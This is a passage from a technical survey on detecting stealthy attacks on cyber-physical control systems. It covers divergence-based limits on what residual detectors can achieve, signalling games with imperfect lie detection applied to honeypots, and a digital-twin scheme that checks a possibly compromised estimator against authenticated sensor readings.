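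The readings and the residuals have the same divergence, since the defender can compute either sequence from the other. This divergence is the sum of two parts, one measuring how far each residual departs from its attack-free distribution and the other measuring how strongly the residuals depend on earlier ones. An attacker who keeps each residual's distribution unchanged can still create a divergence by making the residuals correlated, which a one-step chi-square test would not detect.

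### A small shift over a thousand steps

The one-step chi-square test barely detects a shift of 0.1 standard deviation. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the shift raises the share of steps with an alarm to only 5.1%. Over 1,000 steps, however, the divergence adds up to 5, so the lemma suggests that the achievable false-alarm probability falls to roughly $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

The exact false-alarm probability depends on how many misses the defender accepts. The best test here adds up the residuals. After 1,000 steps, its false-alarm probability is 6.5% if it must detect the attack 95% of the time, and 0.08% if 50% is enough.

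| Steps | Total divergence | Estimate from the lemma | Lowest false-alarm probability with 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% | 6.5% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.23% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.00014% |

The estimate is too optimistic throughout. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (2024) gives a correction to the exponent that grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps at 95% detection, this correction is +5.2, which cancels the −5 from the lemma. A further term of −3.5 accounts for most of the remainder. The lemma gives the right long-run rate but poorly predicts how much a defender can conclude from a short record.

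The example also shows how far a popular test can fall short of the limit. A chi-square test with a window of 1,000 steps and a 5% false-alarm probability detects this shift only about 8% of the time. Adding up the residuals detects it 94% of the time, or 89% if the defender does not know the direction of the shift. The chi-square test does worse because it squares each residual, which discards the sign that reveals a small, persistent shift.

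The best possible detector knows the exact distribution that the attack produces, but a real defender rarely does. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) treats this distribution as unknown to the detector. An attack that satisfies a universal definition of stealth is therefore safe from real detectors too, but one that does not may still go unnoticed for a long time.

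### The greatest loss of accuracy

Bai and colleagues next ask how much an ε-stealthy attacker can degrade the Kalman filter. The attacker replaces the commands on their way to the actuators but does not alter the sensor readings. The attacker knows the system matrices, the noise covariances and the original commands, but cannot predict the noise. The analysis assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the filter has reached steady state.

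The system must also have no invariant zeros. An invariant zero allows a particular pattern of inputs to move the state without affecting the output. If that movement grows over time, an attacker can do great damage without changing the readings.

Let $E$ be the long-run average squared error of the predicted readings, scaled by the normal covariance of the residuals. With $m$ sensors, the theorem gives

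$$E_{\text{attack}} \le E_{\text{normal}} + m(v-1), \qquad v - 1 - \ln v = \frac{2\varepsilon}{m},\quad v \ge 1.$$

The number $v$ is the largest average variance that the residuals can have under the attack, relative to normal.

The proof relies on the truthful sensors. A residual is the prediction error plus independent, fresh measurement noise, so any increase in the variance of the prediction error raises the residual's variance by the same amount. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so residuals with $v$ times their normal variance have a divergence of at least $(v-1-\ln v)/2$ per sensor and step. Setting this bound equal to the permitted divergence gives the largest possible $v$.

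For the cart, which has one sensor, the bound gives the following values.

| ε | Steps until the total divergence reaches 5 | Residual variance relative to normal, $v$ | Root-mean-square prediction error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1 | 1.27 | none |
| 0.0005 | 10,000 | 1.045 | 1.32 | 4% |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | 1.148 | 1.42 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1.516 | 1.72 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.146 | 2.69 | 111% |

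A strictly stealthy attacker can do no damage by this measure. For small ε, however, the trade-off favours the attacker, because the extra variance grows with the square root of ε. Becoming ten times stealthier therefore reduces the extra variance by only about two thirds. For large ε, the extra variance grows roughly linearly.

The bound is exact if the system is right-invertible, which means that its inputs can be chosen to produce any desired sequence of outputs. In this setting, right-invertibility requires at least as many inputs as sensors. The cart is right-invertible. For a system with two inputs and three sensors, Bai and colleagues found an attack that came fairly close to the bound without reaching it, so the true limit for that system is still unknown.

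In right-invertible systems, the original control input is the only critical information for an attacker beyond the system model. Knowing the true state as well does not increase the maximum damage the attacker can do. A defender who can protect only some of the traffic might therefore gain more from encrypting the control commands than from hiding the sensor readings.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, fix how far the attack must distort the state and calculate the smallest divergence per step that the attacker can achieve. Their result covers stable systems with a single state, and the attacker needs to know only how the system's outputs respond to its inputs. Their calculation treats the controller's varying commands as part of the output's normal randomness. A defender who knows the commands can subtract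 their effect, which makes the attack easier to detect than the formula suggests.

### A gap in the proof

The bound of Bai and colleagues depends on the claim that every ε-stealthy attack has a divergence of at most ε per step in the long run. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, and a simple counterexample shows that the claim does not hold in general.

Suppose an attacker tosses a coin once, leaves the system alone if it lands heads, and disrupts it openly if it lands tails. If the defender accepts a miss probability of at most 40%, the detector must raise an alarm against this attacker with a probability of at least 60%. Tails can contribute at most 50 percentage points, so heads must contribute at least 10. Heads comes up half the time and leaves the readings normal, so the detector's false-alarm probability is at least 20%, however long the record is. The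 attack is therefore ε-stealthy for every ε, even though its divergence keeps growing and nothing limits its average damage.

In practice, the defender would quickly catch the open disruption whenever it happened. The case arises because the definition averages over both outcomes of the toss. The theorem holds if the attack is ergodic, which rules out such a toss. It holds for every attack if ε refers to the divergence per step, which is how Fang and Zhu measure stealth.

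### Attacks that are detectable in the end

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, raise a different objection. A limit on the divergence per step allows the total to grow without bound, so for any positive ε the defender may eventually detect an attack that counts as stealthy. They propose a stricter definition, under which an attack is ε-stealthy only if no detector ever has

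$$\beta_k - \alpha_k > \varepsilon$$

at any step $k$. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) uses the same definition. Here ε is a difference between two probabilities, whereas in the earlier definition it is a rate per step, so the same number means different things in the two.

The largest difference any detector can achieve equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$. An attack therefore meets the stricter definition if the divergence of the whole record never exceeds $\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}$. For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01 for the entire attack, whereas the earlier definition allows ten times as much at every step.

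The constant shift of 0.1 standard deviation fails the stricter test quickly. The best detector's advantage over guessing passes 10 percentage points after seven steps and reaches 89 points after 1,000. An attack can stay hidden indefinitely only if its effect on the readings fades.

The more useful definition depends on how long the attacker needs. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives a lower bound of about $\ln(\gamma)/D$ steps on the average delay between the start of a change and the alarm, where $\gamma$ is the average number of steps between false alarms and $D$ is the divergence per step. The bound becomes accurate when false alarms are rare.

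With one reading per second, one false alarm per day and a divergence of 0.005, the delay is at least about 38 minutes. If the operators tolerate only one false alarm per year, this minimum rises to 58 minutes. Such an attack is certain to fail the stricter definition, but an attacker who needs only half an hour may finish before being detected. For a process that runs unattended for months, a patient defender could catch many attacks that count as stealthy under the earlier definition.

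### Lasting damage through false readings

An attack that is stealthy under the stricter definition can still do harm. The cart's constant sensor error from the previous section makes the position estimate permanently wrong, but the residual shifts it causes shrink, and their total divergence over all time is only 0.22. Even the best detector can never do more than 26 percentage points better than a guess, and watching beyond the first few steps gains almost nothing.

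This is consistent with the result that a strictly stealthy attack does no damage, because that result assumes the attacker changes commands but not sensor readings. If the attacker falsifies the readings, the true error need not appear in the residuals, so the first step of the proof fails.

For unstable processes, the damage can be unlimited. Khazraei and Pajic prove that an attacker who controls every sensor and knows the full dynamics can push the process arbitrarily far from its operating point, for any positive ε, if two conditions hold. Without control, the process must be unstable, meaning that nearby starting points eventually lead to states far apart. With the controller, paths from different starting points must converge exponentially fast. Many real systems plausibly come close to meeting both conditions, because engineers often add a controller to stabilise an unstable process.

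Khazraei and colleagues study perception-based control, where the controller uses camera images as well as ordinary sensor readings. They find that a controller that restores the system faster can make it more vulnerable, because it more quickly removes the small disturbance that the start of an attack leaves in the detector's input. A more unstable process also helps the attacker, because it reaches an unsafe state sooner. In nonlinear systems, but not linear ones, a better estimate of the true state lets the attacker come closer to strict stealth.

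These theorems assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls all the sensors that matter, including the camera. If the attacker does not control even one of those sensors, their conclusions may no longer hold, just as occasional authenticated readings limit the error in the cart.

### Making a constant bias easier to detect

Even if no detector can exceed the limit, a defender can try to get closer to it with a simple test. Dong and Teixeira's filter gains for countering a constant sensor bias, described in the previous section, serve this purpose.

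They tested their designs in simulations of a six-room building in which the attacker controls four of the five temperature sensors and introduces the bias slowly. All detectors had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With the ordinary Kalman filter, detection took 43.7 samples on average. A gain designed for the step after the attack begins reduced this to 29.2, and one designed for the long run reduced it to 25.0.

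The improvement depends on an accurate model. When Dong and Teixeira changed the system matrices by up to 15%, the false-alarm rate of the long-run design rose to 1.32%, compared with 0.60% for the Kalman filter. At 20%, the rates were 8.0% and 4.0%. The design that detected attacks most quickly was also the most sensitive to model errors.

Changing the gain does not change the universal limit. For any gain, the defender can recover the readings from the residuals, so the divergence of the whole record stays the same. The new gain does change how much of that divergence a test can detect from a single residual. A defender with enough computing power could instead keep the Kalman filter and test the whole history, although this calculation is harder for an unknown bias that starts at an unknown time.

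### How Gaussian noise affects detection

*Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) points out that in a deterministic system, any change in the output makes the divergence infinite, because normal operation could not have produced that output. An attack on such a system is stealthy only if it leaves the output unchanged. In a noisy system, stealthiness is a matter of degree.

Among noise distributions with the same variance, Gaussian noise makes a small, constant shift hardest to detect. The divergence caused by such a shift is about $\delta^2/2$ times the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a small change in its position. The Gaussian distribution has the lowest Fisher information for a given variance, and *Gaussian Assumption* (2012) uses this result to explain why engineers regard it as the most conservative choice. With Laplace noise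 of the same variance, a shift of 0.1 standard deviation has a divergence of 0.0095 per step, almost twice the Gaussian value, so the defender needs only about half as many readings. The defender gets this advantage only by replacing the chi-square test with one based on the Laplace distribution.

The residuals of a Kalman filter are uncorrelated in normal operation whatever the noise distribution, but this makes them independent only when the noise is Gaussian. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) found that when the noise is not Gaussian, tests of residual size can miss attacks that tests of correlation over time catch.

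## Signalling games with a detector that gives imperfect evidence

An alarm is rarely conclusive, so the defender still has to decide how far to trust the report that caused it. The sender can also choose its reports with the detector in mind. Pawlick and colleagues add a detector to the cheap-talk game and call the result a signalling game with evidence.

Their main example concerns honeypots, decoy computers that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so activity on one points to an intruder. The usual roles are reversed, with the network's owner as the sender, who may deceive, and the intruder as the receiver, who has to avoid being fooled.

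### Types, messages and alarms

Each computer is either a production system, which does real work, or a honeypot. The owner knows the computer's type, but the intruder knows only the prior probability $p$ that it is a honeypot. The owner's message, or label, is the appearance they give the computer. They can leave a honeypot idle, or run a program that simulates traffic and mouse movement so that it looks like a production system. They can also restrict the activity on a production system so that it looks like a honeypot. A label is truthful if it matches the computer's type.

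The detector then raises an alarm with probability α if the label is truthful and β if it is a lie, where β ≥ α. An intruder might, for example, look for traffic that comes from a single automated source. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, describe a timing test that works because some processor instructions run more slowly on the virtual machines that often host honeypots. The intruder picks a run time above which a computer counts as suspicious, and this threshold determines both α and β, as the threshold of a chi-square test does.

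Finally, the intruder attacks or withdraws. Attacking a production system is worth 15 more to the intruder than withdrawing, and attacking a honeypot is worth 22 less. The intruder therefore withdraws when the belief $\mu$ that the computer is a honeypot satisfies $22\mu > 15(1-\mu)$, that is, when $\mu$ exceeds 15/37, or about 40.5%. The owner wants the intruder to attack honeypots and withdraw from production systems, and the choice of label does not directly affect the owner's payoff.

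The intruder updates the belief twice, on the label and then on the detector's output. In terms of odds, the two steps are two multiplications:

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\sigma(m\mid\text{honeypot})}{\sigma(m\mid\text{production})}\times\frac{\lambda(e\mid\text{honeypot},m)}{\lambda(e\mid\text{production},m)}.$$

Here σ is the probability that the owner gives a type the label $m$, and λ is the probability of the detector's output $e$, which is either an alarm or no alarm. Pawlick and colleagues use α = 0.3 and β = 0.9. Suppose 20% of the computers are honeypots and the owner makes every computer look like a production system. The intruder then learns nothing from the label and still believes there is a 20% chance that the computer is a honeypot. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3 and raises this probability to 43%, so the intruder withdraws. Without an alarm,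 the odds shrink by a factor of seven and the probability falls to 3.4%, so the intruder attacks.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes

If α equals β, an alarm is equally likely after a lie and after the truth, so the last factor in the formula is 1 and the game is ordinary cheap talk. The intruder then attacks every computer if fewer than 40.5% are honeypots, and none if more than 40.5% are.

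The owner's payoff jumps at this point. In Pawlick and Zhu's example, the owner gains 1 from a production system that the intruder leaves alone and 5 from an attack on a honeypot, and loses 10 when the intruder compromises a production system. Increasing the share of honeypots from 40% to 41% raises the owner's expected payoff from −4 to about 0.6. The intruder's expected payoff is close to zero on either side of the jump. Pawlick and Zhu warn that an intruder willing to accept a small loss to hurt the owner could therefore do a lot of damage.

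At the other extreme, where α is 0 and β is 1, the label and the alarm together reveal the type with certainty, whatever the owner does. Pawlick and colleagues equate this case with verifiable disclosure in economics, where a sender may stay silent but cannot lie. In their game the owner can still lie, but lying has no effect.

### Why the owner never reveals the type

No separating equilibrium exists. If the owner labelled every computer truthfully, the intruder would be certain of the type from the label and would treat any alarm as false. The owner could exploit this by disguising a production system as a honeypot. The alarm would probably go off, but the intruder would ignore it and withdraw. Lying about every computer fails for the same reason, since the intruder would read each label as its opposite.

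A detector without false alarms makes lying riskier, because any alarm exposes the owner. But if the detector misses even a few lies, the owner still does better by lying, because a truthful owner never fools anyone. Only a perfect detector removes this incentive. Pawlick and colleagues state the result without this exception, although the 2015 paper shows that with a perfect detector any labelling, including a truthful one, is an equilibrium.

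### Five ranges of the prior

The remaining candidates among pure strategies are pooling equilibria, in which the owner gives both types the same label. Whether they exist depends on the share of honeypots. One boundary follows directly from Bayes' rule. If every computer carries the production label, the belief after an alarm is

$$\mu = \frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.3(1-p)} = \frac{3p}{1+2p}.$$

This reaches the belief threshold of 15/37 when $111p = 15 + 30p$, which gives $p$ = 15/81, or 18.5%. With fewer honeypots, even an alarm does not deter the intruder. The same calculation for a production label without an alarm gives a boundary of 82.7%. If every computer carries the honeypot label, the boundaries are 8.9% without an alarm and 67.2% with one.

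| Share of honeypots | Can the owner label everything "production"? | Can the owner label everything "honeypot"? | Intruder's response in the pooling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 9% | yes | yes | always attacks |
| 9% to 19% | yes | no | always attacks |
| 19% to 67% | no | no | none exists |
| 67% to 83% | no | yes | always withdraws |
| above 83% | yes | yes | always withdraws |

Pooling is an equilibrium where the intruder would ignore the alarm. This happens in the outer ranges of the prior, where one type is so common that neither label can be informative enough to change the intruder's decision.

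In the second range, the equilibrium depends on what the intruder would believe on seeing a honeypot label, which the owner never uses. If 15% of the computers are honeypots and the label did not change the intruder's belief, the absence of an alarm would raise the probability the intruder assigns to a honeypot from 15% to 55%. The intruder would then withdraw, and the owner would start to put the label on production systems. The equilibrium therefore requires the intruder to suspect that a computer with the honeypot label is really a production system. That suspicion is reasonable because the intruder already attacks every honeypot, as the owner wants, so the owner could gain only by switching the label on production systems.

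When the alarm does affect the intruder's decision, pooling breaks down. In a network in the middle range where every computer carries the production label, the intruder attacks unless there is an alarm, and so attacks 70% of the production systems but only 10% of the honeypots. Suppose the intruder would also believe honeypot labels unless there is an alarm. If the owner now labels a honeypot truthfully, the detector gives a false alarm 30% of the time, and the intruder then concludes that the label is a lie and attacks. The owner therefore gains by labelling the honeypot truthfully, because its chance of being attacked rises from 10% to 30%.

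No other response by the intruder to the unexpected label would preserve the equilibrium. If the intruder always attacked computers with a honeypot label, the owner would use that label on honeypots, and if they always withdrew, the owner would use it on production systems. Pawlick and colleagues consider only deterministic responses like these, but random ones do not help either. To stop the owner from relabelling honeypots, the intruder would have to attack no more than 10% of the honeypots that carry the honeypot label. With these error rates, they would then attack at most 30% of the production systems that carry it, compared with 70% under the production label, so the owner would relabel production systems as honeypots.

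The argument holds only if the detector's two error rates differ. If its miss rate equals its false-alarm rate (β = 1 − α), a honeypot does equally well with either label, and pooling equilibria also exist in the middle range.

### How mixing restores an equilibrium

In the middle range, both sides have to randomise. At 28% honeypots, the owner gives the honeypot label to 47% of the honeypots and 9% of the production systems. Among computers that carry the production label and set off an alarm, 40.5% are then honeypots, and the share is the same among those with a honeypot label and an alarm. This is exactly the belief threshold, so after an alarm the intruder is indifferent between attacking and withdrawing. (The printed formulas for this case would give 77% and 6%. They contain a misprint, which Zhang and colleagues repeat, but the equations in the original appendix give the right values.)

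The intruder believes every label that comes without an alarm. After an alarm, they believe the label one time in six and otherwise act as if it were false. They therefore attack a truthfully labelled production system 75% of the time, 70% because there is no alarm and 5% because they disregard a false alarm. If the production system is labelled a honeypot, the label sets off an alarm 90% of the time and the intruder attacks in five sixths of those cases, which is again 75%. The intruder attacks a honeypot 25% of the time with either label. The owner has no reason to prefer one label to the other, so they are willing to randomise.

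This guarantees that the intruder chooses correctly 75% of the time for each type, whatever the owner does, even if the owner is irrational or mistaken. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the receiver's payoff is insensitive to the sender's strategy in this way. They do not prove that the mixed equilibrium is the only one in the middle range, but for this detector, checking the intruder's possible responses case by case reveals no other.

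The owner also needs a larger share of honeypots to make the intruder withdraw from everything if the intruder has a detector. The share needed is 41% with no detector, 52% with the weak detector in the 2015 paper (α = 0.5, β = 0.8), and 67% with the detector in the example.

### Which detectors induce truthful messages

Pawlick and colleagues describe a detector by its quality, $J = \beta - \alpha$, and its aggressiveness, $G = \beta + \alpha - 1$. Aggressiveness is positive if false alarms are more common than missed lies, and negative if the detector is conservative and the reverse holds. They then study the truth-induction rate, which is the share of the sender's messages that are truthful.

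With equal stakes, meaning that both kinds of mistake cost the receiver the same, the rate in the middle range is easy to find. An aggressive detector raises so many alarms that the receiver must be undecided after one. Truthful and false messages must then be equally common among those that set off an alarm. If $t$ is the share of truthful messages, $t\alpha = (1-t)\beta$, and so

$$t = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

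For the detector in the example, this is 75%. With a conservative detector, the receiver is undecided when there is no alarm, and the same reasoning gives $t = (1-\beta)/(2-\alpha-\beta)$, which is only 25% for α = 0.1 and β = 0.7.

They prove that, in the three inner ranges and with equal stakes, at least half of the messages are truthful when the detector is aggressive and at most half when it is conservative. In the second range, for example, an aggressive detector allows pooling only on the more common type's label, so most messages are true. With a conservative detector, the only pooling equilibrium uses the rarer type's label, and most messages are lies. Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, summarise the effect of evidence as making most messages truthful, but this holds only for aggressive detectors.

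The equal-stakes condition is necessary. Suppose an intruder with the detector from the example gains 10 by attacking a production system and loses 1 by attacking a honeypot. If 70% of the computers are honeypots, then in the only pooling equilibrium the owner labels every computer "production" and the intruder attacks them all. Only 30% of the labels are true, even though the detector is aggressive.

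The theorem has a more serious problem. It refers to ranges with a unique equilibrium, but the second and fourth ranges have many. For example, with the same detector, equal stakes and 13% honeypots, which is in the second range, the owner could give the honeypot label to 90% of the production systems and 80% of the honeypots. The intruder's belief that a computer is a honeypot then never exceeds 48.2%, whatever the label and the detector's output, so the intruder always attacks. The owner cannot change that by relabelling anything, so this is an equilibrium, and only 19% of its labels are true. The theorem therefore holds for the equilibria that Pawlick and colleagues list, but not for every equilibrium. The payoffs are the same as under pooling, because the intruder attacks everything in both cases.

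A better detector does not always reduce lying, either. In the middle range with equal stakes, raising the detector's quality makes messages more truthful if the detector is aggressive and less truthful if it is conservative. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) find a similar effect in a different model, where the sender commits to a messaging strategy in advance. Their detector is conservative because it never raises a false alarm, and the sender lies more as the detector improves.

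### Which detectors help the receiver

A receiver who knows how often the sender lies can allow for it, so truthful messages and good decisions are different goals. Based on numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues propose that the receiver's payoff never falls as the detector's quality rises at a fixed aggressiveness, and that for a given quality the payoff is highest when the detector's error rates are equal. They leave the proofs to future work.

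Both propositions follow from the equilibria they had already derived. In the middle range the receiver judges each type correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{J}{1+|G|}\right),$$

which rises with quality and falls as the error rates move apart. In the other four ranges the receiver ignores the detector and relies on the prior. The middle range is exactly where using the detector pays better than that, so an improvement can widen the range but never hurt the receiver.

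The table compares three detectors of the same quality, for equal stakes and a prior in the middle range.

| α | β | Type of detector | Truthful messages | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | conservative | 25% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | equal error rates | depends on the equilibrium | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | aggressive | 75% | 75% |

The receiver does equally well with the first and last detectors, although the sender lies three times as often under the first. When the detector's error rates are nearly equal, a tiny change in the threshold can switch the share of truthful messages between about 20% and 80%, with little effect on the receiver's accuracy. A designer who also wants the messages to be truthful, perhaps because other people rely on them, should choose a slightly aggressive detector.

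In practice a designer usually moves a threshold, which changes quality and aggressiveness together. Equal error rates are still best as long as each further increase in α raises β by less, as it does for any likelihood-ratio test. For a one-step chi-square test and a shift of two standard deviations, the error rates are equal at a false-alarm rate of about 22% per step, which few operators would tolerate. The game penalises wrong decisions but not alarms themselves, so its optimal threshold doesn't account for one of the main reasons engineers keep α low.

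### When a better detector helps the deceiver

A better detector does not always hurt the sender, even though the sender wants the receiver to be wrong. Pawlick and colleagues show this with a numerical counterexample that compares three detectors. The owner, who is the sender, does best against the weakest detector with 40% honeypots and against the strongest with 10%. The example does not show how common such cases are.

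The payoffs in the 2015 paper show how this happens. With 10% honeypots and a useless detector, the intruder attacks every system, and the owner's expected payoff is −8.5. With a good detector (α = 0.1 and β = 0.9), the intruder acts on its evidence and withdraws from 10% of the production systems. The intruder also attacks only 10% of the honeypots, but the owner loses little from this because honeypots are rare. The owner's expected payoff rises to about −8.0. A perfect detector would lower it to −9, because the intruder would then attack every production system and no honeypots.

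The owner gains because the detector makes the intruder more cautious, and because an attack on a production system matters more to the owner than an attack on a honeypot. If both attacks mattered equally to the owner, this effect would disappear. In the 2015 paper, both sides benefit from the weak detector when 30% to 40% of the computers are honeypots. At 50%, the detector lowers the owner's payoff from 0.5 to about −2.

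Min and Ederer prove a related result analytically. Their sender wants the receiver to take the same action in every state. If detection is weak and the sender's commitment is even weaker, the sender's payoff rises with the probability of detection. In the state that favours that action, the sender lies hoping to be caught, because a detected lie convinces the receiver of the true state.

### What the model takes as given

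Zhang and colleagues describe the detector as a second move by nature, after the random draw of the type. Neither player controls α or β, and both know them. The intruder's guarantee of 75% depends on this knowledge. If the intruder believes that β is 0.9 when it is 0.6, an owner who knows the true value can lie about every computer, and the intruder will be right only half the time. Sadakane and Tam relax the assumption of a fixed detector by letting the receiver decide whether to pay for lie detection.

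The model also assumes that the sender always wants the receiver to misjudge the type. This suits an owner with honeypots, but an honest sensor does better when the defender recognises it as honest, so applying the game to a physical estimator that may be compromised requires a new justification of the payoffs. The conflict of interest affects the results. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a sender and a receiver whose interests partly coincide, and finds that the sender may reveal everything even when the receiver detects fewer than half of the lies.

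For stealthy attacks, the most doubtful assumption is that the sender can influence the evidence only by choosing between a true and a false message. An attacker who falsifies sensor readings also chooses the size of the error. A smaller error sets off a chi-square alarm less often but does less damage, and a game with one fixed β cannot represent that trade-off.

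## The digital-twin game: a possibly compromised estimator reports to a protected model

Xu and Easwaran, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt the game with evidence to a physical process. The sender is an estimator that supplies the controller and may be under an attacker's control. The receiver is a digital twin that checks each estimate against its own. The estimator can report any value, whereas the sender in Pawlick and colleagues' game has only two messages, and larger falsehoods by the estimator are easier to detect. The payoffs also suit a physical system better, since an honest estimator has no reason to mislead the twin.

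### Two sensor channels

"Digital twin" is a loose term. The US standards agency NIST, in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), defines it as an electronic representation of a real-world entity, such as a building or a process. Empl, Koch and colleagues reviewed 201 publications for *Digital Twins in Security Operations* (2025) and found that researchers use the term for anything from middleware to a full virtual replica. Here the twin is a second state estimator with its own sensor readings.

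The main channel carries accurate readings $y_k = Cx_k + v_k$ without cryptographic protection. A Kalman filter turns them into the estimate $\hat{x}_k$, which the controller uses. The second channel carries coarser readings,

$$z_k = Dx_k + d_k,$$

where $D$ describes which parts of the state these sensors measure and $d_k$ is their noise. Each reading comes with a message authentication code or a digital signature. The twin runs its own filter on these readings and obtains a separate estimate, $\tilde{x}_k$.

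Xu and Easwaran separate the channels because cryptography takes time, and a controller that waits for protected readings reacts late. Their controller never waits for them, so the delay does not affect the process. The twin can even run on a remote computer. The protected readings can be inaccurate and incomplete, as long as they reveal, over time, every part of the state that would not fade by itself.

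The attacker may falsify the main readings or the estimator's output but cannot alter the protected readings. That is a strong assumption, as the heated thermometer example shows.

Many other twins have no protected channel. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a twin of a research reactor that applies the usual chi-square test to the residual. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) fits a Kalman filter to data from two water-system test beds and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the latest 60 residuals and normal ones. In one slow manipulation of a water level, this method raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, while a neural network took 88 seconds. But the filter reads the same sensors that the attacker can falsify, so it can gradually adjust to false readings,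 as the cart's filter does.

### A test on the difference between two estimates

The estimator's report $m_k$ is the message in the game. An honest estimator reports $\hat{x}_k$, while a malicious one can report anything. The twin computes the difference $\varphi_k = \tilde{x}_k - m_k$ and scales its square in the usual way:

$$\chi_k^2 = \varphi_k^\top \Sigma_\varphi^{-1}\varphi_k,$$

where $\Sigma_\varphi$ is the covariance of the difference when the estimator is honest. Two thresholds, $\rho_1 < \rho_2$, divide the outcomes into three results:

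| Value of $\chi_k^2$ | Result $q_k$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| at most $\rho_1$ | 0 | acceptable |
| above $\rho_1$, at most $\rho_2$ | 1 | suspect |
| above $\rho_2$ | 2 | always reject |

In the cart example, the twin uses a protected position sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the main sensor. The twin's prediction error then has a variance of 2.56, compared with 1.62 for the main filter. The difference between the two predictions has a variance of 1.57, far below the sum of 4.18, because the process noise pushes both errors in the same direction. A designer who added the two variances would make the limits 63% too wide.

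Suppose the thresholds are set so that 95% of honest reports count as acceptable and 99.9% fall below the upper one. For a single state variable, the thresholds are then 3.84 and 10.83. A report is acceptable if it lies within 2.46 of the twin's estimate, and the twin always rejects a report more than 4.13 away. The next table shows how these distances depend on the quality of the protected sensor.

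| Noise of the protected sensor relative to the main one | Standard deviation of the twin's prediction error | Largest acceptable distance | Distance beyond which the twin always rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1.27 | 1.85 | 3.11 |
| 2 times | 1.60 | 2.46 | 4.13 |
| 5 times | 2.35 | 4.03 | 6.77 |
| 10 times | 3.24 | 5.90 | 9.91 |

A sensor with ten times the noise lets the attacker cause only about three times as much estimation error, because the twin's filter averages over many readings. Under the ordinary residual test, by contrast, an attack that raises no alarms can increase the cart's estimation error without limit.

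The twin also helps detect a constant sensor error. When the cart's main sensor reads 1 too high, the shift in the residuals fades, but the gap between the two estimates remains. With the protected sensor from the example, the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, so about one report in eight exceeds the lower threshold for as long as the error lasts, compared with one in twenty in normal operation.

These figures depend on the assumption that the twin has access to the command the controller applied. The paper's equation instead predicts the next state as if the controller had acted on the twin's estimate.

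### What each side gains and loses

The payoff of an honest estimator is the negative of its mean squared error:

$$U_{\text{honest}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(m_k-x_k)^\top(m_k-x_k)\big].$$

The honest estimator's payoff does not depend on whether the twin accepts its report, so it always reports the Kalman estimate, even when that estimate will look suspicious. If rejection lowered its payoff, the estimator might do better by moving its report towards the twin's less accurate estimate.

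The attacker's payoff is the same squared error with the opposite sign, but only if the twin accepts:

$$U_{\text{malicious}} = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[(m_k-x_k)^\top(m_k-x_k)\big] & \text{if the twin accepts,}\\ 0 & \text{if the twin rejects.}\end{cases}$$

A report further from the truth benefits the attacker more, but the twin is more likely to reject it. Unlike the attacker in the earlier sensor example, this attacker gains nothing if a rejection disrupts the process.

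The twin loses by making the wrong decision. It cannot observe the true state, so its losses depend on the distance between the report and its own estimate:

| | Honest estimator | Malicious estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Twin accepts | 0 | $\varphi_k^\top Q_1 \varphi_k$ |
| Twin rejects | $\varphi_k^\top Q_0 \varphi_k$ | 0 |

The positive-definite matrices $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ set the weight of false rejections and false acceptances. They can also weight some state variables more heavily than others, such as position more than speed. Under these payoffs, accepting a malicious report carries no penalty if the report matches the twin's estimate, even if both are wrong.

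After a rejection, the twin sends an alarm to the operators. Xu and Easwaran do not specify what the controller should do in the meantime. It could switch to the twin's estimate, for example, but the payoffs in their game do not include the loss from controlling the process less accurately.

### The twin's accept-or-reject rule

Let $\mu_k$ be the twin's belief that the estimator is malicious. Accepting a report has an expected loss of $\mu_k\,\varphi_k^\top Q_1\varphi_k$, and rejecting it has an expected loss of $(1-\mu_k)\,\varphi_k^\top Q_0\varphi_k$. The twin should therefore reject when

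$$\mu_k > \bar{\mu}_k = \frac{\varphi_k^\top Q_0\varphi_k}{\varphi_k^\top (Q_0+Q_1)\varphi_k}.$$

The paper states the equivalent condition for the probability of honesty, which must be at least $1-\bar{\mu}_k$ for the twin to accept. (It calls this value β, which here remains the detection rate.)

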